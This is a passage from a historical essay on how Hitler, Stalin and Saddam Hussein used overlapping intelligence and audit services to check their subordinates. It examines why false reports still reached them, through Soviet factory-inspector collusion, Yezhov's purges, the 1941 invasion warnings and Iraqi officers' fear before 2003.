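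The Abwehr lost its independence because of a defection. In September 1943 a police informer attended a tea party in Berlin where the guests criticised the regime. The arrests that followed in January 1944 alarmed an Abwehr officer in Istanbul who knew one of those arrested, and he and his wife defected to the British. Hitler was furious, and in February he dismissed Canaris and ordered a single intelligence service under Himmler. The SD, which had spent years gathering evidence against the Abwehr, took over its work. Hitler no longer had an independent service to check the reports he got from Himmler's.

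### What the services knew before 20 July 1944

Five months later, on 20 July 1944, Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb in a briefcase under the table at Hitler's midday conference in East Prussia. The bomb killed four people, but Hitler survived. Stauffenberg was chief of staff of the Reserve Army, the troops stationed inside Germany. He and his conspirators tried to seize Berlin using its orders for suppressing unrest, but officers loyal to Hitler stopped them that night.

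Himmler's police already knew about several of the people involved. In August 1943 Himmler had met Johannes Popitz, the Prussian finance minister, who sounded him out about a change of leadership. At the start of July 1944 the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested Julius Leber, a Social Democrat close to Stauffenberg, after an informer reported his meeting with Communists. A few days before the bomb went off, the Gestapo ordered the arrest of Carl Goerdeler, whom the plotters wanted as chancellor. According to the introduction to *The Schellenberg Memoirs*, Walter Schellenberg, who ran the SD's foreign intelligence, wrote almost nothing about the plot, although he "must have known a good deal".

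The police had not learned of the bomb from any of this. Stauffenberg had already carried explosives to meetings with Hitler on 11 and 15 July, and nobody searched him. Some writers have suspected Himmler of letting the conspiracy run in case it succeeded. His meeting with Popitz makes this possible, but there is little other evidence for it. It is more likely that the police missed the bomb because they had informers among the civilian opposition but few among army staff officers, whom the army disciplined itself. The Abwehr was the service best placed to notice a conspiracy of officers, but Georg Hansen, who took over its remains after Canaris and now worked under the SS, was also part of the plot.

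Himmler set up a special commission of several hundred investigators, who soon discovered how far the conspiracy reached. In September 1944 they opened a safe at the army's headquarters in Zossen, south of Berlin, and found Dohnanyi's papers on the plot of 1938. The SD had failed to uncover that plot in six years of watching its rival.

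## Separate reporting lines over the same officials: Stalin

Stalin dominated the Soviet Communist Party by 1929 and ruled until he died in 1953, with separate lines of reporting over nearly every important official. He read far more of what his officials sent him than Hitler did, working through reports every day, writing comments on them and questioning the people responsible. He could often compare several accounts of the same matter. When the reports misled him, it was seldom because he had failed to examine them.

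### Who reported on a weapons factory

*Hierarchies and Markets*, by the economic historians Mark Harrison and Andrei Markevich, traces the reporting lines above a Soviet defence factory. The director answered to a ministry (called a "people's commissariat" until 1946), which had its own plan to meet. The army bought the weapons and kept inspectors inside the factory. Planners, contract arbitrators, auditors and the security police reported to the government or to the Politburo, the small group of party leaders through whom Stalin ruled.

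| Who reported on the factory | To whom | Main weakness as a source |
|---|---|---|
| Director and ministry | The government | Their bonuses and careers depended on the plan |
| Factory quality department | The director | The director was their boss |
| Army inspectors | The defence ministry | The army needed the factory's cooperation |
| Provincial party committee | Party headquarters | It also answered for the plan |
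| Planners | The government and Politburo | Their figures came largely from the producers |
| Party and state control commissions | The Politburo and government | They could investigate only a few cases |
| Security police | Their own chief, and through him Stalin | They gained more by finding enemies than by clearing people |

The control commissions audited officials, looking for fraud, corruption and disobeyed orders. In the 1920s, local party committees in effect chose the members of the commissions that were supposed to check them, and the commissions ended up carrying out tasks for the committees. From 1934, the party's control commission had regional representatives who answered to Moscow.

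Stalin deliberately kept some of these lines apart. In 1927 Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the chief of the general staff, wanted the army to have power over appointments, plans and reports in the defence industry. Stalin refused, probably because he feared what the army and the industry could do together. He also disliked subordinates who covered for one another. He lost faith in Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry, when Ordzhonikidze tried to protect his officials from the purges. He promoted the planner Nikolai Voznesensky, whom the others resented as Stalin's favourite. But when two colleagues, Georgy Malenkov and Lavrenty Beria, made Stalin doubt Voznesensky's loyalty, Stalin had him shot.

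Markevich's *How Much Control is Enough?* finds that Stalin tried to make control efficient rather than employ as many inspectors as he could, and that he had to allow for disloyal inspectors and for a "chaos of orders" from parallel centres of power. On several occasions he deliberately kept the system small and relied on people inside the factories to report abuses.

### Inspectors who caught one lie and joined in another

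A factory that was behind with its plan could still deliver the right number of guns by making them badly. Stalin could easily count guns, but proving that a gun is bad takes time and skill. Harrison and Markevich describe in *The Soviet Market for Weapons* how a reform of 1930 therefore let the army station its own inspectors in the factories. The inspectors could enter any part of a factory at any hour, read all the technical documents and reject anything below standard. Only the defence ministry paid them. They and their staff numbered two or three thousand in 1938 and more than 20,000 by 1940. According to one complaint from 1947, a factory's own quality staff earned about 400 roubles a month, while the army's hired employees got 600 and its officers up to 2,000.

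The army's inspectors rejected a great deal of what the factories made. In January and February 1934 the Tula gun factory made 3,000 carbines and 106 machine guns. The army accepted only 800 rifles and no machine guns, although the factory had presented the carbines 23,000 times, or nearly eight times each on average. In the first nine months of 1940, a munitions factory made 6.6 million shell cases. Its own quality department scrapped 2.74 per cent, and the army's inspector then scrapped a further 10.5 per cent. Harrison and Markevich found little evidence of bribery, and they think the inspectors' privileges helped keep them honest.

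Yet the same inspectors helped factories lie to Stalin about quantities. Harrison and Markevich explain why with an example. The army has 100,000 roubles for a hundred good guns at 1,000 roubles each. The factory can make a bad gun for 500, which is worth only 250 to the army, so it delivers 40 good guns and 60 bad ones. The army gets the full hundred, but they are worth only 55,000 roubles to it and cost the factory 70,000 to make. Both sides would be better off with 60 good guns and no bad ones, since the army would get 60,000 roubles' worth and the factory would spend only 60,000. But anyone in Moscow could see that forty guns were missing, so the bargain is safe for the factory only if the army helps to hide the shortfall.

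They hid it by counting goods that the factory would not finish until the following weeks. In 1944 an army inspector and the director of an armament factory signed a cable reporting that the factory had met 101.5 per cent of its April programme. Both knew that this included part of May's work, and senior officials in the army and the industry had approved it. Army inspectors had reported only two of the false output reports that the party's control commission uncovered. High pay could protect Stalin against inspectors taking bribes, but not against a deal that got the army better guns. The guns did usually arrive, typically five to twenty days late at one factory, so the output in Stalin's figures was often reported early rather than wholly invented, though such delays could still matter a good deal in a war.

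### A tank factory wins a prize

Harrison's *Forging Success* (2010) describes a similar deception at tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals. On 31 August 1943 the factory reported to Moscow that it had met its August plan, but it didn't finish August's work until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44 per cent of that month's plan to complete. The provincial party secretary knew this and told the director to make up the difference by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had met 100.3 per cent of the September plan, which it didn't complete until 15 October.

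On 6 October the minister congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew they hadn't earned it and began to grumble, which probably exposed the scheme. A party control commissioner reported the scheme to Moscow. The party secretary had kept quiet because he too would have looked bad if the plan failed, whereas the commissioner had no output plan to meet.

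Harrison found 88 cases of this kind of fraud that the party's investigators considered proven between 1943 and 1962. Where he could estimate the shortfall, it averaged 22 per cent of the plan. The average case involved five offenders, and in the largest, 76 officials knew about the fraud. They didn't need bribes to keep quiet, because each stood to lose if the truth came out.

The investigators can't have found more than a small share of the frauds in a country with tens of thousands of farms and factories. More than half of their cases came from the areas nearest Moscow, which held a fifth of the population. Those areas supplied less than a tenth of the criminal trials for this offence in 1946 and 1947, so the concentration of cases there probably reflects where the commission looked more than where managers cheated.

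Even when Stalin learned that a factory had failed, he often couldn't tell why. Markevich's *The Dictator's Dilemma* models a ruler who doesn't know whether an order was impossible or the manager was lazy, though the manager does. Punishment alone won't get an impossible order done, and extra steel and workers are wasted on a lazy manager. For a very important order, the ruler can both threaten punishment and send extra resources, so he doesn't need to know the cause. Minor orders don't justify doing both, so he gives up on some that the manager could have carried out, and managers learn that they can sometimes get away with doing little. A second report that explains the failure is therefore worth more to him than one that merely confirms it. Auditors couldn't always supply the explanation, because loyal managers also had to break rules to meet their plans.

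Being frank with an auditor was also dangerous. State auditors found shortages and excess working capital at the Kirov Plant in Leningrad, and the security police later investigated the plant.

### Commissars and commanders

An army division had three reporting channels of its own. The commander reported up the military chain to the defence ministry. A political officer reported to the army's political administration, which was also a department of the party's Central Committee. A "special department" of secret policemen reported to the NKVD, the interior ministry that ran the security police from 1934.

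In 1937 Stalin gave political officers, then called commissars, the same authority as commanders, whose orders needed a commissar's signature. He ended this in 1940, restored it in July 1941 after the German invasion, and ended it again in October 1942. The arrangement gave him a second report on every commander, but it slowed decisions and made it hard to tell who was responsible for them.

Lev Mekhlis, who headed the political administration, could not give an independent account of the 1942 disaster in the Crimea because he had made many of the decisions himself. Stalin sent him there in January as a representative of the high command, and he interfered constantly in the work of the commander, Dmitry Kozlov. When the Germans attacked in May, Mekhlis cabled Stalin to complain about Kozlov. Stalin replied angrily that Mekhlis was posing as an outside observer who bore no responsibility for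 what happened. Stalin later demoted both men.

### Replacing and dividing the police

The NKVD, the security police, watched everyone else, so Stalin needed a way to watch it. In 1935 he made Nikolai Yezhov head of the party's control commission, and Yezhov also monitored the NKVD for him. Yezhov gathered material against its chief, Genrikh Yagoda, and replaced him in September 1936. But Yezhov kept his post at the control commission, so he now ran two of the agencies that were supposed to check each other.

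In the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938, the Soviet police, the NKVD, shot about 680,000 people. Moscow gave each region quotas of people to shoot or send to camps, and regional police chiefs asked for larger ones. A panel made up of the regional police chief, party secretary and prosecutor usually passed these sentences. These officials were among the people best placed to report on one another, and each now shared the blame for every innocent person they condemned. According to earlier research cited in the journal article *Lessons from the Terror*, the chief prosecutor, Andrei Vyshinsky, wanted a strong prosecution service that would compete with the NKVD. But the prosecutors on these panels mostly approved what the police submitted.

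Hübert and Little (2021), in *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations*, use Yezhov to introduce a model of a police chief who may want harsher measures than his ruler does. Yezhov had many chances to mislead Stalin. The two men met 89 times between 30 January and 17 November 1938, according to a count by the historian Paul Gregory that Hübert and Little quote.

Suppose the ruler would treat a group with a severity of 20 out of 100 if he knew that the police had found nothing against it, and 80 if he knew that they had found signs of a plot. His police chief would always like the severity to be 40 points higher than the ruler would. If the chief finds a plot, he has every reason to report it. If he finds nothing, he would like a severity of 60. The truth would produce 20 and a lie would produce 80, which is closer to what he wants, so he lies. In general he will tell the truth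 only if

*b* ≤ *C*/2

where *b* is how much harsher he is than the ruler, and *C* is how far the police evidence can move the ruler's decision. Here *C* is 60, so a chief who wanted at most 30 points more would be honest. If the police have poor informants and their evidence could move the ruler only from 45 to 55, even a chief who wanted 6 points more would lie.

A chief like this will report every plot he detects, but he will also invent others, so the ruler learns very little from his accusations. Hübert and Little show that compromising material on the chief (*kompromat* in Russian) can make him honest again. In their model, a person's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the outcome and what he wants. In the example, lying reduces the chief's dissatisfaction by 1,200, from 40² to 20², so he will be honest if exposure would add more than 1,200 to it. If there is a one-in-ten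 chance that the material will leak even when he tells the truth, exposure has to add at least 1,333.

Stalin reportedly kept such material on his police chiefs. But in the model the ruler later learns what the chief really knew, and Stalin could seldom learn this when the accused had confessed under torture and been shot. Hübert and Little offer no evidence on the accuracy of Yezhov's reports. Later Soviet governments cleared hundreds of thousands of the people convicted under Stalin, which suggests that the accusations were very unreliable. Yezhov's harshness isn't the only reason, because Stalin himself approved the quotas and the use of torture, and police officers who found too few enemies could expect to be treated as enemies themselves.

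In August 1938 Stalin appointed Beria, then the party leader in Georgia, as Yezhov's first deputy. Beria had a strong reason to look for faults in Yezhov's police, since he stood to take them over. In November Stalin stopped the mass operations, blamed the police for the abuses and replaced Yezhov with Beria, who released some of the prisoners. A rival had helped to expose false accusations, as the theory of opposed interests predicts, but Stalin acted on this only when he wanted the terror to end. Beria's investigators then built a case against Yezhov, who was shot in 1940. It included charges of spying for several foreign powers, which were false, like most of the charges Yezhov had brought against others.

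In February 1941 Stalin split the NKVD, leaving Beria the interior ministry and moving the security police and foreign intelligence into a separate ministry, the NKGB, under Vsevolod Merkulov. He reunited them in July, after Germany invaded, and split them again in April 1943. Merkulov had followed Beria from Georgia and served as his deputy, so the two ministries were hardly independent sources for Stalin.

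The other change of April 1943 did more to limit Beria. Stalin took the army's special departments away from him and turned them into SMERSH, short for "death to spies". Its chief, Viktor Abakumov, reported directly to Stalin, who was also defence minister. (The navy and the NKVD had smaller organisations of the same name.) Abakumov had worked under Beria too, but he now had his own access to Stalin and could hope for promotion. In 1946 he replaced Merkulov as minister of state security.

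In 1951 Mikhail Ryumin, one of Abakumov's own investigators, wrote to Stalin accusing his boss of covering up a plot by doctors to murder Soviet leaders. Ryumin was in trouble at work and needed a way out. The plot didn't exist, but Stalin had Abakumov arrested and made Ryumin a deputy minister. These methods stopped any police chief from becoming strong enough to threaten Stalin, but ambitious policemen also learned that a false accusation against the boss could get them promoted.

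### The census of 1937

In 1934 Stalin told a party congress that the Soviet population had reached 168 million, and he later said it was growing by about three million a year. At that rate it would have been roughly 177 million by January 1937, but the census taken that month counted 162 million.

The statisticians could compare this with the registers of births and deaths. Starting from the 1926 census, adding the registered births and subtracting the registered deaths also gave several million more people than the count. Mikhail Kurman, one of the officials responsible, tried to explain the gap and concluded that the registers had missed a great many deaths. Millions of people had died in the famine of 1932 and 1933, often in places where nobody was still keeping proper records. This was close to an ideal cross-check, because the census and the registers had different weaknesses, and Kurman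 could compare them to estimate deaths that neither had recorded.

The police arrested Kurman in March 1937, along with Olimpy Kvitkin, who ran the census bureau. Kurman survived the camps, but Kvitkin and the head of the statistical service, Ivan Kraval, were both executed. In September the government declared the census defective and suppressed the results. It held another in 1939, and Stalin announced a population of 170 million before the statisticians had finished their work. They then published a total of 170.6 million, which historians regard as inflated.

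Stalin had seen the true figure in 1937, so at that point he had deceived the public rather than himself. But anyone who had to count something for him afterwards knew that Kvitkin and Kraval had been shot.

### The warnings of 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 and took the Red Army largely by surprise. The usual explanation, as the Russian historian Mikhail Meltyukhov summarises it in *Упущенный шанс Сталина* (Stalin's Missed Chance), is that Soviet intelligence had much valuable information about German intentions, but Stalin refused to believe it because he trusted Hitler and wanted to put off a war he feared. Steury (2006), in a review of David Murphy's *What Stalin Knew*, mentions one count of 87 separate credible warnings that Stalin received in 1940 and 1941.

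Stalin received warnings of the German attack from several services. Pavel Fitin, the head of foreign intelligence in Merkulov's ministry, had sources inside the German air and economics ministries. Military intelligence ran its own agents, including Richard Sorge in Tokyo, and border troops watched the Germans directly. According to Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?*, a popular account, an intelligence officer in Prague warned on 17 April that the attack would come in the second half of June. Stalin is supposed to have written "English provocation" on the report in red pencil and sent it back. The story may have been embellished, but he certainly suspected the British of trying to provoke a war.

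The reports were less clear than the number 87 suggests. In an interview, *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, Kirill Anderson points out that the Soviet leaders knew Germany was preparing for war and were preparing too. They didn't know when it would start, and the warnings gave different dates. Some of the dates were wrong because Hitler had originally wanted his forces ready by 15 May and later postponed the attack until 22 June. A spy who reported the May date may have been right when he wrote, but by 16 May he looked incompetent or dishonest. Several reports also said that Germany would make demands first, which encouraged Stalin to think he would have time to negotiate.

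Steury adds that some of the evidence now looks stronger than it was. German troop movements in July 1940 weren't necessarily related to an invasion, and Stalin had no particular reason to trust warnings from Churchill or Roosevelt. Hitler also ran a deception campaign. In two letters that Murphy reprints, whose authenticity some may question, Hitler tells Stalin that he has moved troops east to protect them from British bombers and hide his preparations to invade Britain.

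Military intelligence made Stalin's information worse by the way it graded its reports. On 20 March 1941 its chief, Filipp Golikov, sent Stalin a survey of possible German plans. One, with three army groups attacking towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, was very close to what happened. But Golikov concluded that the most likely time for an attack was after Germany had defeated Britain or made peace with it. He also wrote that documents and rumours about a war that spring were probably disinformation from British or even German intelligence. When Sorge sent a warning on 1 June, military intelligence marked it for a list of telegrams it considered provocations.

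Its count of German divisions was misleading too. At the end of May Golikov reported about 120 divisions facing the Soviet Union and slightly more committed against Britain. He had exaggerated the size of the whole German army, and especially the part facing Britain. His figures made an army that was massing in the east look fairly evenly divided between two enemies.

Steury says that Golikov suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's opinions, and that he prospered. His predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, insisted on telling the truth and was shot in October 1941, but the police had arrested him during a purge of air force commanders, and his execution came too late to influence Golikov's reports that spring. Golikov would already have known the danger of his position, though, because the police had shot all four men who had led military intelligence between 1935 and 1939.

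Fitin was braver. On 17 June he and Merkulov went to see Stalin about a report from their source in the German air ministry, who said Germany had completed its preparations and could strike at any time. The report also listed car repair workshops among the first bombing targets, which probably made it less convincing. Stalin wrote an obscene note on it, calling the source a "disinformer". In a recollection printed in Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), Fitin says the meeting left him alarmed for days. Early on 22 June, the day Germany invaded, he was lying awake wondering whether the report really was disinformation when the telephone rang at five in the morning.

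Stalin's reasoning had some merit. If British intelligence had planted all 87 warnings, together they would have been worth no more than one. Even if the correlation between their errors had been only 0.5, they would have been worth slightly less than two, by the formula for the effective number of reports. But Soviet border guards saw German troops for themselves, and German aircraft kept flying over Soviet territory. Stalin should have given this evidence the most weight, because Britain, which he suspected of deceiving him, could not have faked it. It showed that Germany could attack soon, though not that Hitler had decided to.

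No office was responsible for combining and weighing the different services' reports. Stalin did that himself, and he had already decided that Hitler wouldn't attack while Germany was still at war with Britain. As a precaution, he called up about 800,000 reservists and began moving armies west in May and June, but he wouldn't let the troops on the border prepare openly for an attack in case this provoked one. Steury concludes that the intelligence services served Stalin well and that he alone was to blame for ignoring them. This is fair to Fitin but too kind to Golikov, who told Stalin that his suspicions were correct.

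### Checking the bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb project, which Beria oversaw and David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), handled doubtful information much better. By 1945, Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Beria suspected it might be disinformation, but he didn't trust his own scientists either. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, had his colleagues make their own measurements and calculations, mostly without telling them about the stolen papers. Soviet experiments would therefore fail to reproduce the spies' figures if they were false, and Beria could check the scientists' claims of progress against what the Americans had done.

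The scientists had reason to fear Beria, but they couldn't protect themselves by telling him what he hoped to hear, because a test would eventually show whether the bomb worked. Stalin also cared more about getting the bomb than about being right about physics. For their first test, in August 1949, the scientists closely copied the American design because they knew it had worked, although they thought they could make a better one. When the bomb exploded, Beria telephoned Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had watched the American tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946, and asked whether this explosion looked the same.

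## Parallel security services that watch one another: Saddam Hussein and other regimes

Saddam Hussein, an admirer of Stalin, became president of Iraq in 1979 and gave several security services overlapping powers over the army, the ruling Ba'ath Party and each other. No coup removed him in almost 24 years. But his subordinates told him that his army was ready for the American-led invasion of 2003, which took Baghdad in three weeks.

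The invaders captured many of Saddam's files and questioned his officials, so historians know unusually well what those officials had told him. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which looked for his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, faced much the same problem as a ruler, because its prisoners feared prosecution and tended to blame colleagues who had died or fled. Its analysts set some prisoners written homework and checked what they said against captured documents. When the analysts showed Vice-President Taha Yasin Ramadan a document about his part in allocating oil contracts, he gave them details of corruption. Even so, an official who says he lied to Saddam out of fear is also excusing himself, so his word alone is fairly weak evidence.

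### Who watched whom

In *Saddam's Security and Intelligence Network and The Iraqi Security Apparatus*, Al-Marashi (2002) writes that the responsibilities of Iraq's five main security services overlapped by design, to keep them competing and to stop any one from growing strong enough to threaten Saddam. The Ba'th Party's branches also reported, and Joseph Sassoon's *Saddam Hussein's Ba'th Party* (2012), which uses the party's captured archive, shows how closely they kept track of ordinary Iraqis.

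| Service | Main work | Reported to | Whom it watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Security | Protecting Saddam and his palaces | Presidential secretary | The other services, ministries, Republican Guard commanders |
| General Intelligence | Spying abroad, catching spies at home | Presidential secretary | The Ba'ath Party, unions, foreigners, exiles |
| Military Intelligence | Studying foreign armies | Presidential secretary, though nominally part of the defence ministry | Army units, down to battalion level |
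| Military Security | Finding dissent and corruption in the armed forces | The presidential palace | All military units |
| General Security | Political policing | Presidential secretary | The general public |
| Ba'ath Party branches | Organising supporters | Party headquarters, under Saddam | Neighbourhoods, schools, workplaces |

Special Security, with more than 5,500 people, ranked above the other services. General Intelligence had to report all operations to it but was told nothing about Special Security's own. Special Security also placed officers throughout the Republican Guard, the best-equipped part of the army, and they reported outside the Guard's chain of command.

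Saddam had Special Security watched too. According to *Iraq's Security Services*, an annex to the Survey Group's report, he put members of his personal guard into each of the other services around the start of 2001. They reported to Fatik al-Majid, who also monitored Special Security's staff. Fatik saw Saddam almost constantly, which let Saddam watch the circle around his son Qusay, who ran Special Security for most of its last decade.

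All these people were checking loyalty. Special Security had links to every service, but it did not vet their reports. If a military intelligence officer met a suspicious cousin, somebody would probably record it, but nobody was responsible for checking whether his estimate of American strength was right.

The presidential secretary, Abd Hamid Mahmud, also screened almost everything the services sent to Saddam and decided what he should see. Even Qusay had to report to the secretary until 2001. The services had separate agents in the field, but if the secretary held something back, it made little difference how many services had found it. However, their directors met Saddam weekly, alone except for a bodyguard, and could have raised it then. A National Security Council occasionally brought the directors together, but they took most problems straight to Saddam.

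Saddam didn't want the services to interpret what they collected. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), an American military study of his government, quotes him telling advisers in late 1990 that he had forbidden two of the services to draw conclusions about America from the press. He said analysis "is my specialty". General Intelligence later collected a lot of Western writing, including articles by well-known American analysts, but treated material from Masonic organisations and a fringe American politician just as respectfully.

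Mutual surveillance also required a lot of staff. A captured file from about 1999 contains a complaint that there were not enough secret police to watch the secret police who monitored Iraqis on the internet. Watching the wrong person was also risky. Walid Hamid Tawfiq, who directed Special Security from 2001 to 2002, said he lost the post a week after Saddam rebuked him for monitoring someone who turned out to be close to Saddam.

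### Stopping coups

Iraqi officers had often overthrown governments. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis counts six coups between 1936 and 1941 that succeeded at least for a time, and others followed in 1958, 1963 and 1968. Some officers, including members of the Republican Guard, tried to overthrow Saddam, but none succeeded.

The best-known coup attempt began in the autumn of 1994. Hiro traces it to Muhammad al-Shahwani, a retired general living in Jordan whose three sons were officers in the Guard. He took the idea to Iyad Alawi, a leader of the Iraqi National Accord, an exile group, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) backed it. Saddam's security forces arrested hundreds of officers in June 1996, before the coup could start, The Independent reported. A caller who was presumably from Iraqi intelligence recited the plan to a CIA official, named the people involved and suggested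 that the official pack up and go home. The exile group said that firing squads had killed about 120 officers, according to ReliefWeb's *Iraq has executed dozens of army officers after failed coup attempt* (1996). The Independent reported that the number might be as high as eighty.

This plot was not very hard to find. Alawi had publicly announced that he meant to start a mutiny, and other opponents of Saddam thought his group was full of double agents. But any coup that needs many officers is hard to hide from a government with informers in every unit. If each person who joins has a 5 per cent chance of being an informer, the chance that a plot includes at least one is 64 per cent with 20 members and 92 per cent with 50, but only 19 per cent with four. The services failed to prevent an attack in December 1996, six months after the arrests, in which gunmen seriously wounded Saddam's elder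 son, Uday.

Many of Saddam's precautions did not depend on accurate reports. A Guard commander could not move a vehicle, even for repair, without Qusay's written permission. The commander of the Special Republican Guard, which protected the palaces, needed approval to enter their grounds. Saddam kept the Guard's main divisions away from Baghdad and discouraged senior officers from talking to one another. The Washington Institute cites interviews in which Iraqi military leaders said Saddam chose the men who led his most loyal unit for "nepotism, stupidity, and cowardice". Choosing such men probably reduced the risk of a coup, but also the chance that a commander would notice his troops couldn't fight.

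### What Saddam heard about his army

On 23 December 1995 Saddam attended a military conference at which three officers were due to speak. The first, Raad Hamdani of the Republican Guard, said that American technology was pulling further ahead and that American aircraft would destroy any large force Iraq built. He wanted to replace the heavy mechanised army with light infantry that could fight a guerrilla war. Saddam was furious and accused him of being a mental hostage of American thinking. The other two speakers, who had planned to say something similar, changed their reports.

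About two days later, the air force was due to deliver a study concluding that it would be finished as a force by the end of 1996 for lack of parts and training. After Saddam's outburst, it reported instead that its capability would increase by then. All this comes from Hamdani, who had an interest in looking brave, but other officers described the same habit. An air defence general told the Joint Center's interviewers that everyone from first lieutenants up lied to the man above him.

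In December 2002, a few months before the invasion, several Guard commanders decided to tell Saddam how unready their troops were. Shortly before they saw him, his secretary told them, "You must make him happy." They then lied to Saddam about the troops' readiness. After the war, the secretary said that officials had habitually hidden unpleasant facts from Saddam. He and the commanders must have known what had happened to earlier critics. In 1982, during the war with Iran, Saddam asked his ministers for creative ideas, and the health minister suggested that he step down until there was peace. Saddam had him killed and sent the dismembered body to the minister's wife.

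Saddam's weapons advisers misled him in a different way. He was fascinated by science, and inventors with a promising story could bypass the minister of military industry, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who might have turned them down. In January 2000 a retired scientist won Saddam's support for a drone over Huwaysh's objections, but the project never got beyond two prototypes. In late 2002 Saddam ordered the ministry to give a young hacker whatever he needed to infect American satellites with a computer virus. According to Huwaysh, Saddam gave money and cars to people with such schemes, which encouraged badly paid professors to exaggerate their results.

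Saddam liked these back channels because they gave him another check on his subordinates, and they sometimes brought him competing accounts. After the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove his army out of Kuwait, Tariq Aziz chaired the committee that dealt with United Nations weapons inspectors and favoured more cooperation. Saddam's son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who ran military industry, told Saddam privately that the inspectors wanted to destroy purely civilian factories. In fact the factories could also make weapons. The two men had opposed interests, as theorists recommend, but Saddam tended to believe his son-in-law, who fled to Jordan in 1995.

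Fear made subordinates doubt orders as well as distort reports. When Saddam decided before the war to stop hiding information from the inspectors, staff in military industry did not believe it. They had spent years following the opposite policy and were afraid of being caught acting on a misunderstanding. Ramadan had to speak to a mass meeting for three hours to persuade them.

Once the invasion began, party officials in cities along the Euphrates reported that attacks by Saddam's militia were succeeding, although the attackers were dying by the thousands. The American army had gone around most of these cities, so to people inside them it may have seemed to be retreating. The information minister, whose announcements of victory were mocked abroad, was largely repeating what Iraq's leaders were hearing from the front. A party militia commander who met an American tank in the middle of Baghdad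 later said he had had no idea any were near the city.

### Why the reports agreed

Fear made the services eager to report disloyalty and reluctant to report weakness. An informer who exposed a plot accused somebody else and confirmed what Saddam already suspected, but an officer who reported that his tanks didn't work contradicted Saddam and accused himself or his commander.

It could also make them agree without copying from one another. Suppose Saddam thought there was a 50 per cent chance that his army was ready. If it was ready, every service would say so. If it wasn't, each would still say it was ready 95 per cent of the time. Five favourable reports should then raise his confidence only to 56 per cent, and ten only to 63. If he believed that each service would admit 80 per cent of the time that an unready army wasn't ready, five favourable reports would leave him more than 99.9 per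 cent sure that it was.

In this example nobody invents bad news, so a single unfavourable report would settle the question. Hamdani's 1995 speech was therefore stronger evidence than all the favourable reports combined. Saddam rejected it, arguing that Iraq had won the 1991 war and that if Hamdani were right, the officers in the room would all be dead.

Officials who have no reason to fear for their lives can also agree on something false. Before the same war, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. They relied heavily on one defector, whose claims the Iraq Survey Group later disproved. In principle, this kind of mistake is easier to correct than one caused by fear, because someone can trace the reports back to their source.

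During the war with Iran, from 1980 to 1988, Saddam often visited army units and asked pointed questions. These visits were his best means of checking the written reports he received, but by 1998 he had largely stopped making them, probably because he feared assassination. Ramadan sometimes needed three days just to reach him. Meanwhile, the written reports were becoming less accurate.

### Rival forces in other countries

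James Quinlivan's "Coup-Proofing" (1999) compared Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia, whose rulers had ended a run of coups or kept one from starting. He found that they gave the most sensitive posts to relatives and members of their own sect or tribe. They also built a second army alongside the regular one. It had to be strong enough to deal with any disloyal units that could reach the capital, but not to defeat the whole regular army. The rulers also set up several security services that watched the army and each other, and each service reported to the leadership separately. Quinlivan chose regimes that had lasted, so his comparison can't show how many others took the same measures and fell.

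Erica De Bruin collected data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, including governments that coups brought down. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), she found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed where presidential guards, militarised police or militias counterbalanced the regular army. She did not find that counterbalancing made attempts less common. Setting up a new force could provoke a coup attempt, because regular officers resented the new force. An attempt that met armed resistance could also turn into a civil war.

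A new guard may therefore take time to make a ruler safer. About half of all coup attempts between 1950 and 2010 succeeded, according to a count by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. Suppose a ruler faces a 6 per cent chance of an attempt each year, and so a 3 per cent chance of losing power. A new guard cuts the success rate to a third, but the army's anger raises the chance of an attempt to 9 per cent in the first year. His risk of losing power that year is still 3 per cent. It falls to 2 per cent only if he survives until the army calms down and the chance of an attempt returns to 6 per cent.

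Sheena Chestnut Greitens's *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) examines how dividing the security services affects what they know. It compares periods when the police in Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea were more and less divided under authoritarian rule. Greitens argues that a ruler who fears a coup splits his police and recruits them from a narrow group he trusts. The agencies then keep information from each other, and their officers have few contacts in much of the population. Because they can't tell which individuals are dangerous, they hurt many more people.

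In Taiwan, state violence fell after Chiang Kai-shek had his son bring the competing agencies under common direction and the agencies recruited more widely among the local population. In the Philippines, it rose as Ferdinand Marcos divided his forces and filled them with people close to him. Three countries are a small sample, and the growing insurgency Marcos faced might have made any police force more violent. But Lisa Blaydes found a similar pattern inside Iraq. In *State of Repression* (2018), which also uses the Ba'ath Party's files, she shows that where Saddam's government knew least about the population, as in the Kurdish north, it was more likely to punish whole communities for what individuals had done.

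If Greitens is right, dividing the security services can protect a ruler from his officers but leave him knowing less about his people, so more watchers don't necessarily mean better information. Services with overlapping duties might do better if they shared files, but a ruler who fears a coup has good reason to keep them from sharing.

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) examines the effect on the battlefield by comparing how North and South Vietnam, and Iraq and Iran, ran their armies. Regimes that feared their own officers promoted for loyalty, limited training, kept decisions at the top and stopped commanders from sharing information. Their units often fought badly even with good equipment.

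Iraq is her most useful case because Saddam changed his methods during a single war. In February 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, on Iraq's short coastline, and he began to fear losing the war more than he feared his generals. He gave competent officers more freedom, let selected units train seriously and became more willing to hear bad news. In April 1988 the Iraqis retook Faw in less than two days. Better command doesn't explain the whole victory, because Iran was exhausted by then and Iraq also had chemical weapons and American intelligence. Still, the same dictator got much more from the same army once he loosened his controls. After the war he reimposed them.

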